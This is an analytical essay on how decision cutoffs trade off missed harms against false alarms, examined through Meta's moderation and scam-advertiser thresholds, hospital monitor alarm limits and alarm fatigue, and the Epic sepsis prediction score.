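Violent and graphic content makes up about three times as large a share of Facebook views as it did before the change, but only part of the rise comes from the higher cutoffs. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's increase to the company's effort to reduce mistakes. Meta attributes the next increase largely to changes in how reviewers label the samples, and the one in 2026 to world events. The fall in late 2025 followed adjustments to its detection software, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Most other kinds of harmful content stayed at about the same level throughout, which counts in Meta's favour.

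However, an average over all views can hide harm to a small group. According to eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026), a technology watchdog reported in June 2026 that threats against members of the US Congress had risen steeply on Facebook after the change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that hateful comments aimed at lawmakers rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900. An extra 47,000 comments would barely change an average over billions of views, but they matter a good deal to a few hundred politicians and their staff.

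A before-and-after count cannot prove that the cutoffs caused the rise, because American politics may have become angrier over the same period. The watchdog blamed Meta's decision to look less actively for violations. Meta has rejected a similar claim about antisemitic posts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

The January change mostly benefited users whose harmless posts would otherwise have been removed. It left targets of abuse worse off and with more of the reporting to do, because Meta now waits for complaints before acting on milder violations. Complaints don't always get human review. In three cases about posts on the Gaza war, the Oversight Board found that Meta had closed users' appeals for removal after only an automated assessment. Automation can therefore decide the outcome on both sides of the cutoff,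 whether a user wants a post restored or removed.

In April 2025, the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* described Meta's announcement of the change as hasty and noted that Meta had published nothing about any prior study of the effects on human rights. The Board asked Meta to assess whether relying less on automated detection would have uneven effects around the world. The request was sensible because higher cutoffs affect each language differently if the software is better calibrated in some than in others.

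### Better software and banned accounts

Moving a cutoff reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce both. Meta has been replacing its older systems with large language models. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in an early test on adult sexual solicitation, the new system found more than twice as many violations as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models with cutting the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in half a year.

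Meta has also begun to use AI to measure the prevalence of harmful content. If this AI misses the same kinds of posts as the AI that removes harmful content, the reported prevalence will be too low. People would have to label a random sample independently to detect the error.

Mistakes do more harm when the software bans a whole account. In March 2026, Meta promised that people would make the final decision on appeals against such bans. Four months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the software was deleting accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only to more AI. Meta's promise and Constantin's report may both be accurate if few appeals reach a final decision. By then, the Oversight Board had raised "due process concerns" about account bans, as Bell (2026) reported in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for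 banning accounts are baffling*.

### The 95% rule for advertisers

In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software calculated at least a 95% certainty that the advertiser was committing fraud.

By the same arithmetic as for comments, a 95% cutoff implies that one wrongful ban is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in business. If the software's scores were well calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 advertisers it rated 90% likely to be frauds would be frauds, and all 900 could keep advertising. A ban can ruin an honest business, so it should require more certainty than hiding a comment. But people can lose their savings to a fraudulent advertiser, and Meta's safety staff estimated in May 2025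 that its platforms played a part in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

A high cutoff for bans would be easier to defend if a person checked the advertisers just below it. A $100 check that prevents 80% of a $10,000 loss is worth making whenever the probability of fraud is above 1.25%, by the formula c/(rL). Meta's main response to suspected fraudsters below the 95% cutoff was to charge them more.

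Meta used what it called penalty bids. Its software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be a fraud before they compete for space in an auction, and a likely fraud that falls below the cutoff has to pay more to win. Suppose an honest shop bids $10 for a space and a suspected scammer must bid $15 to beat it. A scammer who expects to make $12 from the space will drop out, while one who expects $20 will pay. That income comes from victims, so in this simple case the penalty removes the less profitable scams and leaves those that take the most from people. Meta also collects $15 instead of $10. An honest advertiser under suspicion would pay the extra too.

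Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the penalties were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said tests after the launch showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue. If that is right, the penalties did some good and did not make Meta money overall, but a ban would have done more good in the cases where the software was right about the advertiser.

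Meta also counted strikes against advertisers, and the number it allowed depended on how much they spent. It would block a small advertiser only after flagging the account at least eight times for promoting financial fraud. Some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open.

Allowing large advertisers more strikes can be reasonable, because an honest company that runs 100,000 ads will collect 500 strikes if the software wrongly flags only 0.5% of them. A fairer rule would use the share of ads that break the rules, but Meta has not always acted on a high share either. It found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, violated its policy on deceptive practices, and responded by charging the company higher prices. Meta says it later cut ties with the company. Because a larger advertiser reaches more potential victims,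 the expected harm is greater, and Meta should have set a lower cutoff for large advertisers instead of a higher one.

### Revenue and the choice of cutoff

Meta projected internally that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. The ads with the clearest signs of fraud earned about $7 billion a year, while managers expected fines of up to $1 billion. A company that counted only its own money would have no reason to ban a scammer, even if it were 100% certain of the fraud, because the revenue would exceed the fine. Meta did ban some scammers, which shows that it gave weight to other things, such as its users' trust. But its accounts don't include victims' losses, which are most of L.

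Meta also tied enforcement to revenue more directly. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take any action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, about $135 million. That is roughly 4% of what Meta earned from the clearest scam ads in six months. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the team's manager wrote. Revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake counted toward the limit, so each mistake reduced the amount of scam revenue the team could block.

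A limit like this can act as a hidden cutoff. A team that starts with the most certain cases and works down has to stop when its allowance runs out, however likely the next case is to be fraud. Acting against one large advertiser can also use as much of the allowance as acting against thousands of small ones, which gives staff a reason to leave the large one alone.

Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. One figure in the documents partly supports this. In 2025, Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns that had brought in a combined $67 million a month. Losing that income for two months would have used up almost the entire allowance, unless other advertisers bought the space.

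### Ads that run until someone checks them

Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies, whose ads had special protection. When the software flagged one, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. According to an internal document, the delay was long enough for scammers "to accomplish their objectives". OpenAI's newer monitoring rule instead stops flagged activity unless staff can show that the alarm is false.

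In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

In May 2025, Meta staff examined 800 accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month. Accounts with the agencies' protection ran more than three-quarters of that amount. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, and first checked that the staff responsible for growth would not object. Meta told Reuters that these numbers were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

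Rob Leathern, who once ran the part of Meta that dealt with such abuse (Fortune, 2025), told Reuters that the levels of prohibited advertising in the documents were "not defensible".

No cutoff would have caught some other scams, because Meta's written rules did not cover them. Police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, and its staff concluded that only 23% broke a rule. The rest, such as ads for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A classifier that applied the rules perfectly would still have left about 112 of the 146 online.

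User reports did not make up for what the cutoffs missed. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. The staff aimed to dismiss no more than 75% of valid reports in the future.

Horwitz also tested the system from outside by placing ads through agencies that Meta listed as trusted partners. The ads promised a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. They ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people. Submitting ads known to break the rules is one of the few ways to find out what a trigger misses without waiting for victims, and a regulator could submit enough of them to estimate how often it misses them. Meta took down its list of partners and began to review the programme after Reuters told it about the agencies.

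### Meta's reply and the response from regulators

Stone called the documents a "selective view" and the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", because it counted many legitimate ads. He did not give a corrected figure. He said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. Meta later put the year's total at 159 million and said it had removed 92% of those ads before anyone complained.

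It is hard to judge from these numbers how much fraud remains. Meta's staff had estimated that users saw 15 billion high-risk scam ads a day, but that counts each appearance, and one ad can appear thousands of times. User reports can fall because there are fewer scams or because people have stopped expecting an answer. A prevalence figure for scam ads, like the one Meta publishes for violent posts, would be more useful.

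After the first article, two US senators asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate and "pursue vigorous enforcement action where appropriate". According to the internal documents, the SEC was already looking into ads for financial scams. A British regulator had found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of all payment-related scam losses in 2023. According to an internal document from November 2024, Meta's leaders had decided to do more to vet advertisers only when regulators were about to act. Stone denied that this was company policy.

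## Alarm limits on hospital monitors

Alarm limits on hospital monitors flag far more than nurses can check, the opposite problem from Meta's cutoff for banning advertisers, which was so high that many likely fraudsters stayed in business. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that manufacturers choose settings with low specificity on purpose. The formula c/(rL) justifies this choice up to a point, since missing a cardiac arrest is much worse than walking to a bedside for nothing. But if constant false alarms make nurses respond late, even the real alarms prevent less harm.

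### What sets off an alarm

A bedside monitor tracks measurements such as heart rate, blood oxygen, breathing and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when one of them stays outside its limits for a few seconds. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris et al., 2014) lists the default settings in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. The alarm sounded if a patient's heart rate fell below 50 or rose above 130 beats a minute, or if blood oxygen saturation fell below 90%. The manufacturer's upper limit for heart rate was 150.

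Software also searches the heart's electrical signal for dangerous rhythms. It reports asystole, a stopped heart, if it finds no beat for about five or six seconds. It reports ventricular tachycardia after six or more beats in a row that start in the lower chambers, at 100 a minute or faster. The most urgent alarms beep continually, while the least urgent appear only as text on the screen.

None of these rules depends on what the patient is doing or what the doctors already know. Brushing teeth can make the signal look like a lethal rhythm. A patient who is being treated and whose heart rate has been 135 for days sets off the same alarm as one whose heart has just begun to race.

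### The count in San Francisco

Drew and colleagues stored all 2,558,760 alarms from the five units' 77 beds in March 2013, when 461 patients spent a total of 48,173 hours on the monitors. About 1.15 million alarms were for heart rhythm, 610,000 for measurements outside their limits, and 790,000 for technical problems such as a failed electrode. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

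Four nurse researchers then judged whether audible alarms for six types of heart rhythm were real, mainly by checking the signals from all the electrodes. Pairs of them rated 300 alarms separately and agreed on 95%. Of the 12,671 alarms they judged, 88.8% were false.

| Alarm | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers without pumping) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole | 792 | 67% |
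| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause of three seconds between beats | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (50 to 100 beats a minute) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Slow ventricular rhythm (50 beats a minute or fewer) | 1,260 | 97% |

One patient produced 45% of these alarms, which makes the overall figure look fragile. But even if all 5,725 of that patient's alarms were false, the false share among everyone else's would be

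(11,251 − 5,725) / (12,671 − 5,725) ≈ 0.80

and if some of that patient's alarms were real, it would be higher still.

Most of the electrodes picked up only a weak signal from the same patient's heart, so the monitor kept missing beats that one chest electrode picked up clearly. In 91% of the false asystole alarms across all patients, a heartbeat was visible in at least one of the seven available signals. Software that checked all seven could have avoided most of these alarms without changing any limit.

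Even the real alarms often required no treatment. Guidelines recommend treating ventricular tachycardia in hospital only if it causes symptoms and lasts at least 30 seconds. The researchers found 168 real alarms for this rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Of these, 12 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, and all 12 episodes were life-threatening.

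Some alarms came from limits nobody had adjusted. One patient with a persistent irregular rhythm had a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135, just above the limit of 130. The monitor produced 15,433 alarms for the high heart rate and almost as many for the rhythm, together an average of 211 an hour over six days. The nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and switched the rhythm alarm to a silent message.

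The researchers examined the alarms and not the hours between them, so the study cannot show how many emergencies the monitors missed.

Newer counts from other kinds of unit are also high. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments, on average one every 30 seconds in the urban and academic hospitals and one every two minutes in the rural one. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A short alarm may reflect a real dip in a baby's oxygen, but it is often over before anyone can reach the bed.

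### Alarm fatigue

Clinicians who hear alarms all day can become desensitised to them and respond late or not at all, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 at a prestigious American medical center. Several low heart-rate alarms had sounded before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

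In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) measured how much alarms slow nurses down. They filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia over 210 hours, and timed how long a nurse outside a patient's room took to come in or look through a window or door. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led to, or should have led to, treatment or a consultation with another clinician. Only 12.9% of alarms about patients' condition were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on the general ward.

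The researchers then compared response times with the number of nonactionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours. These are the estimates from their statistical model:

| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Response time in intensive care | Response time on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
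| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

In the ward's raw data, however, the median response was slightly faster after 80 or more such alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes). But the slowest quarter of responses took about 58 minutes or longer in the noisiest periods, compared with 18 minutes or longer in the quietest. The slowing came from some very long waits rather than a general slowdown.

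The study included too few nurses for the researchers to adjust for workload or how ill each child was. A nurse might have responded slowly because another patient needed help, not because of earlier alarms.

The team's larger study did not find the same effect. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* says the team filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, but 1.2 minutes for alarms about lethal rhythms. Nurses with one patient took 3.5 minutes, and those with more than two took 10.6.

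Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, about one in 235, and nurses responded to those in under a minute on average. The hospital takes this as evidence that the nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would matter. They responded faster if the child had already needed help after an earlier alarm, and more slowly if the family was in the room. Much of the delay looks like sensible triage, because a nurse who rushed to every alarm would have neglected other patients.

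There are still hints of fatigue in the results. Response times grew a little longer with each hour of a shift, and nurses with at least a year's experience took twice as long as newer ones, 8.8 minutes against 4.4. That could be fatigue built up over years, or experienced nurses may be better at judging what can wait. Fifty actionable alarms are also too few to rule out occasional, dangerously long delays. If one in 100 actionable alarms had such a delay, a sample of 50 would still have a 61% chance (0.99^50) of including none.

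In Sweden, Johansson and colleagues found that staff took only slightly longer to confirm alarms when alarms were more frequent. The median time to confirm a high-severity alarm was 11 seconds, and an extra 128 alarms an hour added one second. For low-severity alarms, the median was 132 seconds, and about five extra alarms an hour added one second.

These studies show that staff leave most alarms unanswered for some time, much as doctors dismiss many automatic drug warnings. It is uncertain how much recent false alarms slow their response to a patient in real danger, so the studies support a weaker claim than the usual one.

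### Deaths that hospitals report

The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from a body that accredits American hospitals, lists 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty of the patients died and 13 permanently lost some function. One man, in intensive care with a head injury, set off alarms as his heart rate rose and his blood oxygen fell. Staff responded only after an hour, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. He had suffered irreversible brain damage and died several days later.

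Hospitals report most of these events voluntarily. The Joint Commission warns that the reports cover only a small proportion of events and advises against using them to estimate frequencies or trends. The US Food and Drug Administration's database contained 566 alarm-related deaths from January 2005 to June 2010, about 103 a year, compared with 23 a year in the Joint Commission's. Industry experts thought even the larger count was too low. The high share of deaths in the alert, 82%, probably reflects which events hospitals report, since a delay that a patient survives is easy to overlook.

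The alert also doesn't show how many of these patients would have been saved if there had been fewer alarms. The Joint Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor, which fits the 36 events in which someone had wrongly turned off an alarm. But in 30 events the alarm system was absent or inadequate, and in 25 events staff could not hear it everywhere they needed to. The patients in those events might have needed more alarms or louder ones.

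### Opposite changes in Boston and San Francisco

After the count, UCSF changed its default settings so that accelerated ventricular rhythm triggered a silent message instead of an audible alarm. The rhythm had caused 4,361 audible alarms in a month, although guidelines recommend no treatment for it in hospital. None of these alarms coincided with an emergency call for a cardiac or respiratory arrest, but only 224 of them were real, so the data are consistent with such calls accompanying up to about 1.3% of real alarms. The guidelines are therefore a stronger reason for the change than the month of data.

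At Boston Medical Center, the only alarms before life-threatening heart rhythm problems had been at the lower "warning" level, according to *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue* (Linson, 2014). The hospital raised warnings to crisis alarms, which require immediate action, and nurses adjusted the settings for individual patients. Audible alarms fell during a six-week test on a heart-monitoring unit, and the hospital extended the changes to all its medical and surgical wards.

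More urgent alarms made a unit quieter, probably because nurses can let a warning repeat all day but have to deal with a crisis alarm, and the surest way to stop a needless crisis alarm from coming back is to correct the limit that caused it. Drew and colleagues were not persuaded, and saw no reason to disturb staff with an urgent alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which patients tolerate well.

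Neither raising an alarm's level nor silencing it changes which events the monitor detects, but staff may no longer notice an event if its alarm is silenced. Boston's adjustments to individual limits carry more risk than its change of level, because a monitor with a heart-rate limit of 150 will not sound an alarm at a dangerous rate of 140, however loud the alarm is. Linson reports that patient safety also improved, but arrests are too rare for six weeks on one unit to show whether staff missed fewer of them.

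### Waiting a few seconds

Hospitals can also make an alarm wait before it sounds. A 15-second delay removes alarms for events that end within 15 seconds and makes the rest sound 15 seconds late. A wider limit instead removes alarms for small deviations, however long they last. If a patient's oxygen saturation falls to 89% and stays there for an hour, a 90% limit with the delay will trigger an alarm, but an 88% limit without it won't. If the saturation drops to 80% for ten seconds every minute, the 88% limit will trigger an alarm each time, but the delayed alarm will never sound.

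Longer delays and lower limits could greatly reduce the number of alarms. Drew and colleagues cite an estimate that lengthening the delay before an alarm sounds from 5 to 15 seconds could cut alarms by 70%. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* used the records of 962 patients to compare combinations of limits and delays. An 88% limit with a 25-second delay gave 62% fewer oxygen alarms than a 90% limit with a 15-second delay. Both results come from stored data, so neither could show what happens to patients when staff hear fewer alarms.

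Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management*, too, reports measures of noise. A setup meant for general surveillance, with wide limits and a 15-second delay, produced a combined rate of 4.2 alarms per monitored day, compared with 83 for critical-care settings. A nurse's exposure to alarm sound during a shift fell from 1.2 hours to 3.6 minutes.

A delay matters more when staff would otherwise have come quickly. In the larger Philadelphia study, a 15-second delay would add about 2% to the median response time of 10.4 minutes, but 21% to the 1.2 minutes for a lethal rhythm. In the UCSF data on ventricular tachycardia, waiting 10 seconds would have removed 85% of the real alarms, all for episodes too short to need treatment under the guidelines. Waiting 30 seconds would have removed 93%, but staff would have learned of all 12 life-threatening episodes half a minute late. Drew and colleagues thought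 a 30-second delay was too extreme.

### Evidence on patients

*Evaluation of two SpO2 alarm strategies during automated FiO2 control*, a small randomised study, measured patients' condition as well as the number of alarms. Each of 21 newborns in intensive care spent time under both tight and loose oxygen alarm settings. The loose settings cut the median number of alarms from 5.2 an hour to 1.6. The share of time the babies spent with too little or too much oxygen did not differ between the settings, and the confidence intervals were narrow.

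In one respect, the loose settings may have been less safe. Over 98 days, 14 episodes of excess oxygen lasted three minutes or more, and 11 of them occurred under the loose settings. If both settings were equally safe and used for equal periods, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. A machine adjusted the babies' oxygen automatically, so the result may not hold where nurses adjust it by hand.

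Two larger projects in children's care reduced alarms and found no harm. Philips, which makes monitors, summarises both (Philips, 2026). In the first, by Pater and colleagues, a children's hospital cut its initial alarm notifications from 71 to 22 per monitored bed day. Safety outcomes, including calls to the medical emergency team and transfers to intensive care, did not change. In the second, conditional rules for when an alarm sounds reduced the median number of alarms by 75% in a paediatric intensive care unit and by 82% in another unit. Emergency calls, intensive-care transfers and similar events did not increase.

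The findings suggest that hospitals can remove a large share of alarms without obvious harm, but they don't show that patients become safer. If alarm fatigue often delayed treatment, one might expect outcomes to improve when alarms fell by two-thirds. Pater and colleagues found no improvement in the outcomes they measured, although these were probably too rare to reveal a modest benefit.

Fewer alarms may not relieve the staff. A transplant and cardiac intensive care unit switched off many rhythm alarms, lowered the alarm volume and added a 10-second delay to oxygen alarms. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* concludes that these changes and a standard training session were not enough to improve alarm fatigue.

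Larger trials would help. Veeva's *Impact of an alarm management protocol on noise pollution and patient safety* describes one that assigns 514 intensive-care patients either to a restrictive alarm protocol or to their nurse's preferred settings. According to Syfrah, the trial measures how long patients have potentially dangerous heart rates, blood pressure or oxygen levels, along with serious adverse events and response times. These measures are much more closely related to patient harm than the number of alarms is.

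Even this trial is small for measuring the worst outcomes. At UCSF, 3.7% of the patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest during the month. A trial would need about 1,200 patients in each group, almost five times as many as this one has, for an 80% chance of detecting that a protocol had halved that rate.

A planned trial in London will test whether alerts help at all. In *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, 200 patients on two surgical wards will wear continuous monitors, but only half of the monitors will send alerts. Nurses will still check everyone's vital signs every four to six hours. Because the monitors will record in both groups, the researchers should be able to see what staff missed without the alerts, which a count of alarms cannot show.

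### Who may change a limit

Accreditation rules do not specify alarm limits. Since January 2026, the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) have required hospitals to identify their most important alarms, considering the risk to patients if nobody responds and whether each alarm is needed or only adds to noise. Hospitals must also have written policies on suitable settings, when staff may change or disable an alarm, and who has the authority to do so. OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) notes that the new goals, which replaced the National Patient Safety Goals, introduced no new requirements.

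Letting hospitals set the numbers is reasonable, because a limit that suits adults after surgery would be useless for newborns. But a hospital can meet these requirements on paper without changing its default settings. On the Philadelphia wards in the first video study, nurses needed a physician's order to change a limit, while nurses at UCSF could adjust the settings themselves but often didn't. Requiring an order makes it harder to silence an alarm carelessly, but also harder to correct a bad limit during a busy shift.

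Adjusting limits to each patient reduces nonactionable alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* cites a project in which changing the limits for heart rate and breathing by about 15% cut these alarms by up to 43%, but urges caution about the evidence. Drew and colleagues propose that the monitor prompt the nurse to adjust limits. If a patient's heart rate averages 135, the monitor could offer to raise the limit, and once treatment has brought the rate down to 90, it could offer to restore the default. Without the second prompt, the raised limit would stay in place after the patient had improved, and the monitor would miss a relapse.

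Researchers are also trying to automate the choice of limits. *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* describes a German project called INALO, which uses AI to suggest limits for individual patients from their monitoring data, medical records and earlier alarms. Treating every alarm that staff ignored as unnecessary would be risky, since some may have been real. The software could also widen the limits step by step as a patient slowly gets worse.

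Other systems replace separate limits with a single predictive score, which still needs a cutoff. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* compares such a score with conventional cutoffs at the same number of alarms per bed per day, so the new system can't look better just because it sounds more alarms.

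## The Epic sepsis score

Hundreds of American hospitals use a score that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The score comes with records software from Epic Systems, which had 42% of the American acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Sepsis contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, are also common in other illnesses.

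Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the software uses data from a patient's record, such as test results and medications, to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the cutoff for an alert. Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6. At two public hospitals in Houston that also used 6, a warning interrupted doctors and nurses when they opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached the cutoff.

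### A cutoff of 6 in Michigan

Andrew Wong and other Michigan researchers applied this cutoff to scores from 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. They reported the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases. It generated alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. The number of cases it caught was therefore 2,552 − 1,709 = 843, which gives

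sensitivity = 843 / 2,552 ≈ 33%, and positive predictive value = 843 / 6,971 ≈ 12%

Alerts on a random 18% of hospitalisations would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases and been right 6.6% of the time, so the model did a little less than twice as well as chance.

Epic objected that the cutoff was too low for doctors and nurses. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said such a low value suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. But 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher cutoff would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds missed at 6.

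Changing the cutoff can't fix a model that ranks patients badly. Researchers measure ranking with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Epic model's AUC in Michigan was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

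Epic also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. If a nurse took five minutes to check each hospitalisation, the checks would take about three hours for each patient whose treatment might have started sooner. For a disease this deadly, that would be well worth it if one check per hospitalisation were enough, alerts came early enough to help, and nurses checked the 38th patient as carefully as the first. Alarm fatigue makes the last assumption doubtful.

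### More alerts from fewer patients

In the spring of 2020, hospitals postponed planned operations and filled up with COVID-19 patients. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) applied the same cutoff of 6 before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case, counting at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
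|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had 410 more alerts a day with 35% fewer patients, and two weeks later the daily total had passed 1,500. Healthier patients staying at home could explain a rise in the share of patients with alerts but not in the number of alerts, so the hospitals must also have had many more patients with high scores.

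The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may not all have been false. Many of the new patients were severely ill, and an earlier study had found that the model ranked COVID-19 patients about as well as other patients. If sepsis had become more common, a larger share of alerts could have been right. But hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, which may not have suited patients with a virus. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. A higher cutoff would have kept the alerts for the highest-scoring patients, but the staff would have had to choose it during an emergency, with little data on the new disease.

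### Scores that echo a doctor's suspicion

Even a correct alert helps little if the doctor already suspects sepsis. Suppose a doctor orders blood cultures and antibiotics at 2:00. The orders push the score past 6 at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3:00. A standard evaluation would count this as 45 minutes' warning, although the doctor had acted before the alert. This could easily happen with Epic's first version, because antibiotics were among its inputs.

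Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much of the model's accuracy came from cases that doctors already suspected. They used 77,582 hospitalisations in Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers then recalculated the results using only scores from before the first such order.

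| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With only the earliest scores, 5% of alerts were right, about what a hospital would get by picking patients at random, since about 5% of all hospitalisations involved sepsis. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's data encode clinicians' own suspicions, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

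That is probably only part of the explanation, because any model has less data early in a patient's stay. The researchers also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. When they removed scores from after the first sign of treatment, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On this rough comparison, more than half of Epic's drop could come from having to predict earlier, and the rest from losing the doctors' orders.

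The first version's alerts also came late in Houston. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits in 2023 to the emergency departments of the city's two public hospitals. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. Only 550 of the 5,433 patients with sepsis developed it within six hours after an alert.

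A warning before the formal onset of sepsis can still be too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they would have started seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition that many models are trained to predict. People who know they are reading about possible sepsis may act sooner than they would on a busy ward, but the gap is large. A model that perfectly predicted Sepsis-3 three hours ahead would still have given its warning four hours after these clinicians, on average, would have started treatment.

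Epic replied to Kamran's study that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and published evidence of benefits to patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. One before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model.

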